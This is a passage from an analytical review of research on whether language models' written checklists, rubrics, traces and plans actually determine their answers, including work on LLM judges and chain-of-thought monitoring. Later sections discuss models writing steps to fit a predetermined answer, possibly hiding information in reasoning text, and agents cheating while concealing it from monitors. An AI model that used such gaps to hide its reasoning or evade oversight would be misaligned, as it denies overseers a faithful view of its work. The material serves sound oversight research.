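Finally, the model can usually continue reasoning after the change, so it has to do only one small calculation at a time. In the checklist and trace experiments, where answers often failed to follow edits, it had to answer immediately. In the lookups, Qwen3-4B could also have used the extra reasoning to check the edited name against the facts in its prompt, but in most cases it continued from the new name.

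None of these studies varied the conditions separately, so it isn't clear which matters most. The lookup task would make this fairly easy to test. Asking for the answer straight after the changed step would leave the model no room to continue, and replacing the invented words with real countries and capitals would let it guess.

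## Ways to force the answer through the structure

A model's grade depends less on a grading checklist than its answer to a long multiplication depends on the intermediate steps, because the model can grade the student's answer directly. To make the grade follow the checklist, developers can instruct or train the model to follow it, hide the student's answer when the model assigns the grade, or have a program calculate the grade. Instructions and training only discourage the model from grading the answer directly, whereas hiding the answer or using a program can prevent it.

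### Telling the model to follow the structure

Somov and colleagues also tested two stronger versions of their standard instructions. The detailed version warns that someone may have altered the structure from outside, and tells the model to prefer the structure wherever it contradicts the original context. The most forceful version calls the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", says it overrides even common sense, and says that only compliance with it matters. The table gives the strong faithfulness rate under the standard instructions and both stronger versions.

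| Model | RiceChem | AVeriTeC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.52 → 0.62 → 0.63 | 0.31 → 0.31 → 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.27 → 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.26 → 0.28 → 0.35 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.67 → 0.67 → 0.68 | 0.46 → 0.49 → 0.65 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.75 → 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.50 → 0.59 → 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.64 → 0.65 → 0.66 | 0.59 → 0.69 → 0.75 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 0.70 → 0.85 → 0.86 | 0.10 → 0.01 → 0.01 |

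(These AVeriTeC figures agree with the main results. The lower set mentioned earlier survives only in the text of the paper's appendix.)

Somov and colleagues conclude that stronger instructions bring limited and inconsistent gains. That is fair for the two 8-billion-parameter models in their main comparison, but not for some larger models. Qwen-3 32B followed the edit in 59% of its self-consistent AVeriTeC cases under the standard instructions and in 90% under the most forceful ones. They also say that more forceful wording adds little once the instructions mention the possibility of an edit, but Qwen-3 14B and 32B made most of their AVeriTeC gains after that point. However, Qwen-3 32B's accuracy on unedited claims fell from 0.72 to 0.58 as it followed more edits.

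Some of the declines probably have little to do with following the checklist. Qwen-3 235B's near-zero AVeriTeC rates almost certainly come from output that the scoring program couldn't read. Qwen-3 8B's self-consistency on AVeriTeC fell from 0.72 to 0.44, lower than guessing between two verdicts would give. Among the cases that remained self-consistent, it followed the edit 48% of the time, up from 43%.

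The strong rate can also hide an improvement. Llama-3.2 3B matched the edited RiceChem checklist 21% of the time under the standard instructions and 57% under the most forceful ones, but its strong rate rose only from 0.05 to 0.11 because it rarely agreed with its own checklist. Averaged over all twelve models, the post-edit rate rose from 0.58 to 0.66 on RiceChem and from 0.55 to 0.59 on AVeriTeC. These are decent gains for a few added lines of text, but the instructions are far from making the structure a bottleneck for the answer.

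On CRUXEval the stronger instructions had almost no effect. Qwen-3 8B scored 0.30 under all three versions, and Qwen-3 235B stayed around 0.15. This weakens the argument that a model is right to answer 8 when the program really returns 8, because the most forceful instructions explicitly tell the model to follow the trace in any conflict, and the models still didn't. The argument still has some merit, since the same prompt also asks for the function's return value.

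### Training the model to follow edits

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Somov and colleagues built their pairs from edited structures. For the silicon student, the prompt x would contain the question, the student's answer and the edited checklist with six items marked True. The preferred response $y_w$ is 6, which follows the edit, and the rejected response $y_l$ is 7, which they call "stubborn". Let $r$ be the probability of $y_w$ divided by the probability of $y_l$ in the model being trained, and $r_0$ the same ratio in the original model. The loss is

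$$\mathcal{L} = -E\left[\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{r}{r_0}\right)\right].$$

Here σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which is 0.1 in the paper, controls how far the model may move from the original. Suppose the original model gives 6 a probability of 0.3 and 7 a probability of 0.6, and training changes these to 0.8 and 0.1. The ratio of the first probability to the second rises from 0.5 to 8, and the loss for this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.56.

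They trained two models this way and averaged the results over three runs. The table compares each model before and after training. The last column, which divides the strong rate by the self-consistency rate, gives the share of self-consistent cases in which the model followed the edit.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | F_ID | F_Strong | Followed the edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3 8B, RiceChem | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.63 → 0.86 | 0.52 → 0.73 | 83% → 85% |
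| Qwen-3 8B, AVeriTeC | 0.63 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.93 | 0.31 → 0.29 | 43% → 31% |
| Qwen-3 8B, TabFact | 0.46 → 0.79 | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.19 → 0.26 | 68% → 79% |
| Qwen-3 8B, CRUXEval | 0.46 → 0.59 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 0.37 | 55% → 62% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, RiceChem | 0.17 → 0.34 | 0.35 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.29 | 77% → 94% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, AVeriTeC | 0.72 → 0.71 | 0.51 → 0.50 | 0.26 → 0.29 | 51% → 58% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, TabFact | 0.46 → 0.76 | 0.20 → 0.22 | 0.17 → 0.18 | 85% → 82% |
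| Llama-3.1 8B, CRUXEval | 0.24 → 0.49 | 0.32 → 0.41 | 0.22 → 0.34 | 69% → 83% |

DPO mostly seems to have made Qwen-3 8B better at matching its grade to any checklist, including its own. Somov and colleagues single out the rise from 0.52 to 0.73 on RiceChem as evidence that DPO teaches a model to follow edits, but self-consistency rose by about as much, and the gap between the two rates grew slightly, from 0.11 to 0.13. The improvement is still useful to a teacher, though the model already gave the right count for 71% of edited checklists before training.

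The clearest gain in following edits is Llama-3.1 8B's on RiceChem, but it applies only to the one-third of cases in which the model was self-consistent. The model's gain on CRUXEval is uncertain because the strong rate had a standard deviation of 0.14 across the three runs.

The strangest result is Qwen-3 8B's on AVeriTeC, where the model became far more accurate and almost perfectly self-consistent, yet followed edits less often among its self-consistent cases. Its accuracy after training, 0.92, is higher than the 0.83 it scored without a checklist, so the training may have improved its ability to judge claims directly from the evidence.

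The training pairs could have had this effect. When the edit is a correction, the preferred response is the true verdict and the rejected one is the model's earlier mistake. A model can learn this preference by reading the evidence more carefully and ignoring the checklist. Only counterfactual edits, where the preferred response contradicts the evidence, penalise the direct path from evidence to verdict. If most of the AVeriTeC pairs were corrections, DPO may have strengthened that path instead of weakening it as intended. Training on counterfactual pairs alone would test this explanation.

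Paul and colleagues had already tried to train this kind of dependence into free-form reasoning. Their system, FRODO, uses two small models. The first writes the reasoning, and DPO trains it to prefer correct reasoning to reasoning that is irrelevant or leads elsewhere. The second reads the question and the reasoning, then answers. It learns to give the correct answer after correct reasoning, and also a different answer $y_l$ after altered reasoning $r_l$:

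$$\mathcal{L}_{counter} = -\log P(y_l \mid x, r_l).$$

The question x is the same both times, so a model that answers from the question alone can't satisfy both demands. A further term asks for the correct answer to score at least one point higher with the correct reasoning than with the altered reasoning. (The paper prints this term with a sign that would reward the opposite, presumably by mistake.)

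Paul and colleagues then gave the second model altered reasoning from GPT-4 and measured how much accuracy it lost. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, a model with 3 billion parameters lost 32.2 points after ordinary training on reasoning and 39.9 after FRODO. On QuaRel, a set of questions about how quantities affect each other, the loss rose from 29.2 to 31.2. Without the counterfactual term, the FRODO losses fell to 34.6 and 28.7, so that term accounted for most of the increased dependence on the reasoning.

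However, FRODO also raised StrategyQA accuracy from 65.1% to 82.1%, and a model with more correct answers can lose more of them when its reasoning is altered. If the drops are measured from those accuracies, each model lost 49% of its correct answers. On QuaRel, each lost about a third. FRODO clearly produced better answers, but these numbers are weak evidence that its answers depend more on the reasoning.

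### Hiding the input

Even a well-trained model can look back at the question if the question is still there. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, therefore remove it. The model reads the question and writes its reasoning. The question then disappears, and the same model has to predict the answer from the reasoning alone. ("Markovian" describes a process whose next step depends only on its current state and not on earlier ones.) In the notation of the first section,

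$$P(m, y \mid x) = P(m \mid x)\, P(y \mid m).$$

The last factor no longer contains x, so the graph is a chain by construction.

An untrained model often writes reasoning that makes little sense without the question, so Viteri and colleagues train it with reinforcement learning. The reward compares its reasoning m with reasoning m′ that a frozen copy of the original model π′ wrote for the same question:

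$$R = \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid m) - \ln \pi'(y \mid m').$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and y is the correct answer. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.1 given the old reasoning and 0.8 given the new, the reward is ln 8, or about 2.1. For each question, the model writes several versions of the reasoning, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A penalty keeps the text close to what the original model might have written, and a length limit of 50 to 150 tokens restricts how much information the reasoning can contain.

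The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison model had the same training but still had access to the question when it answered. The last column shows how many more percentage points of accuracy the model without the question lost than the comparison model when the researchers damaged the reasoning.

| Task | Untrained | Question visible | Question hidden | Extra loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
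| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 19.6 | 63.3 | 57.1 | 5.3 |
| SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 18.0 | 43.3 | 42.3 | 11.2 |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 | −1.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1 | 78.6 | 79.9 | 25.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 21.4 | 68.7 | 55.5 | 4.4 |

The rise from 19.6% to 57.1% on GSM8K overstates how much the model learned. In the hidden-state experiments by Mehrafarin and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of GSM8K problems just by writing out its steps. The untrained model's 19.6% is low partly because of the set-up, and its MMLU score is even below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

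The fair comparison is between the two trained models, where hiding the question lowered scores modestly, by 13 points on MMLU and 6 on GSM8K. The other differences are within the margin of error. MMLU questions come with several answer options, which the model would have to fit into its reasoning to use later. The size of the drop also depends on the details of training. One variant, which leaves out part of the reward's gradient, scored 62.2% on GSM8K with the question hidden, almost the same as with it visible.

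Removing the question also does not ensure that a model learns to write useful reasoning. The smaller Qwen3 4B improved from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K but reached only 0.5% on the long additions.

Viteri and colleagues damaged the reasoning by deleting tokens, replacing characters or digits, or cutting text from either end. They present the larger losses of the model that couldn't see the question as evidence that hiding the question makes the answer depend more on the reasoning. But that model had nothing else to read, so its extra losses are more informative about how far the comparison model could fall back on the question. The comparison model could do so easily on school science but not at all on the additions, where replacing a fifth of the characters made each model lose roughly half its correct answers. This fits the idea that a long calculation makes a model use its steps even when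 it can see the question. The two models also lost about the same amount when the researchers replaced only the digits in GSM8K reasoning.

But the answer can depend on the reasoning while hardly depending on its individual steps. After training, the model's worked addition ends with "The answer is 761", so the model only has to copy the answer from that sentence. If someone changed an early sum but left that sentence alone, the model would probably still answer 761, even though the reasoning is the only text available to it. Lanham and colleagues noticed the same pattern in ordinary reasoning, where the model almost always stated its final answer in the last steps.

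A checklist without a total line doesn't have this weakness, and a developer can hide the input without any training by using two calls to the model. The first call fills in the checklist, and the second receives only the checklist and the counting rule. Hiding the input is harder on TabFact and CRUXEval because their decision rules need part of it. On TabFact, the developer could hide only the statement from the second call, and on CRUXEval, only the program lines the trace already covers.

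### Letting a program compute the answer

In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) have a language model translate the question into code, which ordinary software then runs to get the answer. In one example, Gabrielle has a daughter, Dorothy, who has a son, Vincent, and the question is how Vincent is related to Gabrielle. The model writes that Vincent is Dorothy's son and that Dorothy is Gabrielle's daughter. A program then applies the stored rule that a daughter's son is a grandson. If someone changes "son" to "daughter" in the model's first line, the program will apply a different rule, regardless of the story.

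Other systems take the same approach with different software. Lyu and colleagues mention two 2022 projects, PAL and Program of Thoughts, in which the model writes Python. *Logic-LM* (2023) translates problems into formal logic for a solver, and *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) adds a way to relax the formal constraints when the solver finds no unique answer. Somov and colleagues' tool experiment applies the same idea to checklists, queries and traces.

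The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of OpenAI's Codex, a model from 2022 that wrote the code in the main experiments.

| Task | Answer only | Written reasoning | Program computes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 19.6 | 63.3 | 72.3 |
| Working out dates | 51.3 | 59.9 | 81.6 |
| Family relationships | 42.0 | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Planning for a kitchen robot | 82.5 | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| StrategyQA | 63.9 | 72.5 | 63.0 |

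The program helped most on tasks that required calculation. When Lyu and colleagues had Codex write the same code but predict the result itself, accuracy fell by 50.8 points on GSM8K. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points on robot planning, where each action in the answer corresponds to one line of the plan. Using a program made results worse on StrategyQA, whose questions mostly need facts rather than calculation. Syntax errors in the code caused 29% of the program's failures on questions that only written reasoning got right.

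A guarantee of this kind covers only what the software runs. The code in Lyu and colleagues' system includes plain-English comments that break the question into smaller ones, but nothing forces the code to match them. A reader without programming experience will naturally read the comments, but editing them doesn't change the answer.

*Logic-LM* describes its reasoning as faithful as long as the model has formulated the problem correctly. In the causal sense used here, the reasoning is faithful even if the formula is wrong, because the solver's answer, though wrong, still depends entirely on that formula. An incorrect formula does cast doubt on whether the structure represents the question.

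### What a bottleneck can carry

Researchers who classify images have dealt with a similar problem for years. In a concept bottleneck model, one network predicts named concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, from a photograph of a bird, and a second network predicts the species from those concepts alone. If the first network gets the wing colour wrong, a person can correct it and the species prediction should improve. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) credits the design to Koh and colleagues (2020).

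The concepts often encode information that their names don't describe, a problem known as leakage. In a "soft" model, the second network receives a probability for each concept, and the exact value can encode this extra information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which the concept "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, because that helps the model classify a person as male. The answer still depends entirely on the concepts, but a reader who sees a high value for "young" will misunderstand why the model gave that answer.

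Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't hurt performance. One way to detect it is to look for accuracy that is too good. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as

$$\Lambda = \max(\text{ACC}_{model} - \text{ACC}_{optimal},\ 0),$$

where the second accuracy belongs to the best possible predictor that sees only the true concepts. If the true concepts support at most 70% accuracy and the model reaches 76%, the other 6 points must come from information that the labels don't name. Correcting such a model can make it less accurate, because the true value overwrites the hidden information.

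"Hard" models pass on only a yes or no for each concept, so there are no decimals that could carry extra information. The loss of accuracy can be small. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026), a soft model correctly identified 67.5% of birds and a hard one 67.3%. On photographs from 100 categories, the scores were 39.3% and 38.0%.

A checklist of True and False marks is hard in this sense. Eight marks allow only 256 combinations, and the counting rule uses only the total. A hundred tokens of free text allow vastly more, so a model could in principle hide the answer in its choice of words. Viteri and colleagues argue that the penalty for unusual text discourages this. They also found that as training progressed, Llama's reasoning became more useful to other models, including GPT-2, which is too weak to decode anything sophisticated. This is good evidence against a secret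 code, but weaker evidence that the steps matter, because GPT-2 can also benefit from reasoning that states the answer at the end.

How the two networks are trained also matters. In the "independent" version, the first network learns only from human concept labels and the second only from the true concepts. In the "joint" version, they learn together, so training to predict the right species also shapes the concepts. A language model that fills in a checklist and then grades it is more like the joint version, since one network does both jobs and fills in the checklist with the grade still to come. Markovian training is also joint, because it rewards reasoning that makes the correct answer likely.

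Park also points out that standard concept bottleneck models treat concepts as unrelated, so correcting one never changes the others, even though a bird with a black crown usually has a black throat. Park's own model groups concepts into typical combinations, so correcting one also shifts the probabilities of the rest. The chemistry rubric contains two items that are related in this way. When the researchers changed "correctly explains" the link between potential energy and ionization energy to False, they left the item for a partial explanation at False. A sensible grader might have changed that item to True and kept the grade at 7. This would count as a failure to follow the edit under the counting rule, even though the grader had taken the edit into account.

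### Structures filled in to suit an answer

Hiding the input and running a program both control the step from structure to answer, but not the step from input to structure. A model could read the student's answer, decide that it deserves a 5, and mark five items True to match. A program would count them and return 5. If the teacher then changed a False to True, the program would return 6, and it would follow every other edit too. The system would have a perfect strong faithfulness rate even though the marks were not the reason the model chose the grade.

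Such a model must already have an answer when it starts writing, and the studies of activations showed that models sometimes do. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging individual chains of thought, counts an explanation built around a predetermined answer as unfaithful. Edit tests can't detect such explanations, because replacing the model's marks removes any influence the predetermined answer had on them.

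Hard labels don't prevent this kind of leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as a predicted concept containing more information about the answer than the true concept does. A mark that is True only because the total has to be 5 fits that definition.

Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that although their constraint makes the reasoning sufficient for the answer, the model could still work out the answer while reading the question and justify it afterwards. They think this is unlikely in practice. Lyu and colleagues also acknowledge that their translation stage is "still opaque".

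Codex's scores help show when a model could be writing its steps to fit an answer it already has. On GSM8K, it answered only 19.6% of problems correctly when it had to answer at once, but 72.3% when a program ran its code. It therefore can't have written the code to fit a correct answer it already had for most of the problems it solved. On StrategyQA, it scored about the same both ways, 63.9% and 63.0%, so it could often have chosen the answer first and then written down facts that led to it.

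When the answer to a StrategyQA question was right, human raters judged the code and comments fully correct only 66.7% of the time, compared with over 90% on maths problems. For example, Codex correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's conquests, but its chain stated that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. Lyu and colleagues attribute such cases to chance, which is plausible when there are only two possible answers, but the same pattern would appear if the model had written the chain to fit the answer.

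Grading with a checklist is closer to StrategyQA than to GSM8K, because a model can form an opinion of a short student answer without a long calculation. The developer could make it harder for the model to fit its marks to that opinion by borrowing from the independent version of the concept bottleneck. The model would judge each item in a separate run, without seeing the other items or any mention of a grade, and a program would add up the results. A fluent answer might still make the model too generous on every item, but the model could no longer adjust one mark to make up for another.

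## What this means for inspecting, correcting and monitoring structured reasoning

A teacher can use a model's checklist in at least three ways. She can read it to learn why a student got a 3, edit it to change the grade, or have someone look through hundreds of checklists for signs of bad behaviour, such as a habit of rewarding long answers. The table lists what has to be true for each use to work and what evidence would show it.

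| Use | What has to be true | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading it to learn why | The marks led to the grade, and they leave out nothing important | Edits to the marks, and changes to the student's answer while the marks stay the same |
| Editing it to change the answer | The new grade matches the edited marks | The share of edits that the grade follows |
| Monitoring it for bad behaviour | A monitor detects the behaviour more often with the text than without it | Tests on cases where people already know whether the behaviour occurred |

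A system can support inspection, correction or monitoring without supporting all three. If a program adds up the marks a model gives, changing a mark always changes the total, but the original marks may still be a poor explanation of how the model judged the student. If a model writes "long answer, so probably thorough", a monitor can learn from that sentence that the model may be favouring length, even if deleting it would leave the grade unchanged.

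### What the teacher can rely on

On the chemistry grading task, Somov and colleagues measured a self-consistency rate of 0.82 for Qwen-3 14B, a post-edit rate of 0.77 and a strong faithfulness rate of 0.67. If the same rates held for 1,000 gradings, with one edit to each checklist, the results would look like this:

| | Matches the edited checklist | Doesn't match it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
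| First grade matched the model's own checklist | 670 | 150 | 820 |
| First grade didn't match | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| Total | 770 | 230 | 1,000 |

Before editing anything, the teacher would see 820 grades that agree with their checklists. After the edits, 670 of those would still agree and 150 would not, and nothing on the original sheets distinguishes the two groups.

A mismatch between the model's first grade and its original checklist is a useful warning that the model may not follow corrections. It follows 82% of edits when the two matched, but only 56% when they didn't. Still, if the teacher corrected 30 checklists, she should expect about 7 of the new grades to differ from her count. She can find those 7 by counting the marks herself, but then she no longer needs the model's grade.

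Her results could be somewhat worse than these rates, which combine corrections with counterfactual edits. She makes only corrections, and most models followed those less often on this task.

A grade can also be wrong even when it matches its checklist, as often happened on this task, so the teacher still needs to read the student's answer. If she changes the marks she disagrees with and adds them up herself, the grade will reflect her judgement. She can't rely on the model to update the grade when she corrects a mark, or on the original marks to show why it gave the original grade.

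Some corrections belong in the rubric rather than the checklist. The teacher accepted "sucks the warmth out of you" because she knows how her students write, which the rubric doesn't cover. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that models come closest to human raters when a criterion points to something visible in the text. They tend to err in the same direction when its meaning depends on the raters' habits or on who the writers are, for example people still learning English. The data can't rule out other causes, such as a tendency to avoid top scores. But if the teacher keeps making the same correction, writing her convention into the rubric is worth trying, because it doesn't depend on the model following an edit to the checklist.

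### Whether a judge's item scores determine its verdict

Researchers also use language models to judge essays, summaries and other models' answers. A rubric-based judge often scores several criteria and then gives an overall verdict. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) introduced schematic adherence, a measure of how much of the verdict the criterion scores explain.

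*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) sets out the calculation. With $f_j$ for the score on criterion j and o for the overall verdict, one fits the equation

$$o = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j f_j + \varepsilon$$

and then a second equation that adds the squares and products of the scores. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two R² values, where R² is the share of the variation in verdicts that an equation accounts for. It ranges from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini.

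At 0.10, a reader learns very little from the criterion scores about why the judge reached its verdict. The paper treats the unexplained part as "implicit bias", though random variation would also lower the figure. A high value is weaker evidence that the verdict depends on the scores, because the calculation uses only unedited output. A judge that chose its criterion scores to match an overall impression would also get a value near 1.

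*RubricOpt* (2026) describes a judge that may have worked in this way. With an older prompt, it produced only four different sets of criterion scores across 288 responses, and at least two criteria had a correlation of 1.000. The current prompt asks for two strengths and two weaknesses before any score and reserves the top score for concrete extra rigour, such as re-checking a calculation. The paper reports 822 different sets of scores with this prompt, but these must come from a larger sample, because 288 responses can't produce that many. The average correlation between criteria fell from 0.378 with the old prompt to 0.195 with the current one. This shows that the judge no longer gives every criterion nearly the same score, but not that the scores affect a verdict.

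An LLM judge's scores also don't show which criteria it distinguishes internally. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares two judges' scores on four criteria with the internal features associated with each criterion. The pairs of criteria that shared the most features were not always the pairs with the most similar scores.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested judges more directly by changing labels that shouldn't affect the verdict. They had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compare two summaries of a document. In most tests the summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so neither was better. The researchers labelled one as a language model's work and the other as the work of older software, asked for a verdict, and then swapped the labels.

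| What the judge had to do | Verdicts that changed with the labels |
| --- | --- |
| Choose and explain | 76–85% |
| Consider four named criteria, then choose | 76–82% |
| Write notes with quotations for each criterion, then score from those notes alone | 5–22% |

Naming the criteria made almost no difference. It made the judges slightly worse in another test, where the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. Judges with named criteria moved towards the padded summary by 9 to 14 percentage points, judges without them by 4 to 11, and judges with fixed notes by at most 2.

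Fixing the notes first looks promising, but the comparison has weaknesses. The printed prompt for the named-criteria judges requires only a verdict and an explanation, so those judges didn't have to fill in anything for each criterion. The judges with fixed notes declared a tie in 82% to 94% of cases when they saw no labels. A tie is the right answer for two paraphrases, but a judge that nearly always declares one has few verdicts to change. A test on summaries that differ in more than wording would show whether the notes help when there is a choice to make. Tapwal and colleagues also give no confidence intervals.

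### A judge whose total comes from a program

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, don't let the judge choose the total. Their system, RULERS, works as follows:

1. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist, which the system then reuses unchanged for every text.
2. The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence, and software checks the evidence against the text.
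3. A program combines the marks into a score for each trait, such as organisation.
4. A formula fitted to 200 human-scored examples turns the trait scores, along with some signals of uncertainty, into a final score.

Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human raters on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance agreement, and large disagreements count more than small ones. On student essays, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.46 when it graded directly, 0.54 when the researchers adjusted those grades to the human scale, and 0.71 with RULERS. The adjustment alone explains about a third of the improvement. On summaries, the scores were 0.33, 0.37 and 0.40, and the difference between the last two is within the margin of error.

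A fixed program now computes the final score from the judge's output, but a teacher could no longer predict how a correction would change that score. Suppose a trait has eight items and a scale from 1 to 6. Marks that add up to 9 out of a possible 16 give 1 + 5 × 9/16 = 3.8, which rounds to 4. If the teacher raises one item by a point, the result is 4.1, which also rounds to 4, so her correction changes nothing. The final formula also includes squares and products of the trait scores, and it doesn't guarantee that a higher trait score will raise the final one. Someone who wants editable grades would do better with a simple sum, even if it agrees less well with human raters.

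A model that follows its rubric can also give a poor verdict if the rubric is poor. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) survey work on rubrics in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* and report that carelessly generated ones lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on a benchmark for judges from 55.6% to 42.9%. In a study of expert legal work, rankings from rubric scores correlated at only 0.150 with true quality, compared with 0.908 for rankings from comparing pairs of texts. On tasks like these, a model that bypasses its rubric may well give a better verdict, but the rubric then no longer explains that verdict.

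### Agents' written plans

An agent is a model that works through a task by taking actions and reading the results. Many agents write a plan first, which a supervisor may want to read or change. Reading or changing the plan is useful only if the plan affects what the agent does later.

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, studied Llama-3.1-70B in a text game about household chores, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. They asked the model for a plan before its second action. They then gave it two versions of the history, identical except that one left out the request and the plan. Before each action, they measured how much the model's activations differed between the two versions, on a scale where 0 means the activations point in the same direction. Over 80 tasks, the difference averaged 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. A smaller Llama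 model showed a similar drop.

The experiment doesn't show that the agent forgets its plan after one step. At the first action, the plan is the most recent text in one history and missing from the other, so any text inserted there might make a large difference. Mehta and Datta didn't run the further controls they say are needed to isolate the effect of the plan's content, including filler of the same length, plans with their steps shuffled, and paraphrases.

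Both histories also contain the thoughts and actions that the agent wrote after making the plan, so the comparison measures only the plan's direct effect on a later action and misses any effect through earlier actions. An agent that followed its plan perfectly could show the same drop. The drop also didn't appear in 15 tasks with Qwen3-32B, where the difference grew over time to about 0.13.

A separate test measured success when the software deleted old messages to save space. Llama-3.1-70B completed 56.7% of 150 runs with the full history and 22.0% when it kept only its instructions and the last four messages. When it also kept the plan, it completed 20.7%, or two fewer runs. The agent evidently needed information that wasn't in the plan, including its earlier observations. Mehta and Datta never changed the content of a plan, so their results don't show whether a supervisor could redirect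 an agent by editing it.

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the logic of the first step in a GPT-4o agent's reasoning, let the agent continue from there, and had a second model rate how similar the new answer was to the old one. He counted a violation if the answers were nearly the same. The violation rate was 92% on general knowledge, 96% on science and 20% on mathematics. This pattern fits the earlier evidence that models bypass their steps most often when they can recall the answer.

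The percentages deserve little weight. The paper announces 500 queries but discusses 30 audits, of which 23 (76.7%) were violations. The three category rates can't come from 30 audits, because they require at least 12, 23 and 5 cases, or 40 in all. The agent also wrote every later step afresh, and Khanzadeh reports that it often noticed the contradiction and went back to its usual answer. This is reasonable if the agent says so openly, but the method counts it as a violation. He reports no control with a harmless edit. The questions required knowledge or calculation, so the results are weak evidence about plans for action.

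Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verify Before You Commit* that agents store and reuse their reasoning, so an unsupported assumption can affect many later decisions. Their system looks for such assumptions, contradictions and circular arguments, and repairs them before the agent acts. With Llama-3.1-8B, it answered 43.7% of one set of multi-step questions exactly right, compared with 38.3% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 43.1% for a method in which several models debate. Yuan and colleagues call a step "faithful" if the available evidence supports it, but such a step can still have no effect on what the agent does.

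### Four properties that can come apart

Much of the confusion about monitoring comes from treating one kind of evidence as if it were another. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four properties:

- Visibility means that an observer can see some reasoning text.
- Faithfulness means that the text reflects the internal computation behind the answer.
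- Localizability means that researchers can find a compact part of the model and change the behaviour predictably by altering it.
- Monitorability means that a particular monitor detects the behaviour in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline.

In the first case study, DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code. When the researchers removed a direction in its activations associated with identifying a flaw, its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. Removing random directions changed the verdict in 5 to 11. This is some evidence that the written step corresponded to something inside the model that affected its answer.

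A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. Although the jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, it was right only 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by calling every analysis correct. In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that hidden null characters would make a program write past the end of its memory. This can't happen, because all the relevant functions stop at the same null character. Two human reviewers rejected the claim, but the jury accepted it unanimously.

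The jury's failure shows that access to reasoning doesn't make a monitor competent. It is weaker evidence that faithful reasoning can be hard to monitor, because the evidence that this reasoning was faithful is borderline (p = 0.051 for the changed verdicts). It is probably also harder to judge whether a security analysis is technically correct than to notice that a model has written down a plan to cheat.

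In the other case study, the prompt said that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. GPT-5.4, acting as monitor, correctly identified whether the hint had changed the answer in all 22 test cases. But every changed case ended in the hinted answer and every unchanged case in the correct one, so a rule based only on the final answer would also have scored 22 out of 22, and the reasoning text added no measurable benefit. Seven activation-patching tests failed to find a compact part of the model responsible for the effect, though Li and colleagues say that one may exist.

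They propose that every claim about oversight should come with a "licensing statement", which names the property and the text examined, and labels each link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. In the expert-hint study, they list the link from the reasoning to the answer as assumed because nobody had edited the reasoning. Edit tests like those of Somov and colleagues supply evidence for this link.

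### Why imperfect reasoning text can still help a monitor

Other researchers think that monitoring needs much less than full faithfulness, and Li and colleagues summarise several of their arguments. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) distinguish reasoning that justifies a decision from reasoning that a model needs to reach it. They argue that monitoring a model in use only requires that a monitor can catch harmful behaviour. Their main finding is that models have difficulty evading monitors when the task requires a chain of thought. This fits the argument about long calculations, since a model doing a harmful task with many steps should have to write down some of its work.

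Suppose an agent cheats in 20 of 1,000 runs and its reasoning reveals the cheating in 14 of them. A monitor that catches those 14 is well worth having, because the developer learns that the problem exists, roughly what it looks like, and that it occurs in at least 14 runs. But she can't conclude that the other 986 runs are clean, since the agent also cheated in six of those without revealing it in its reasoning.

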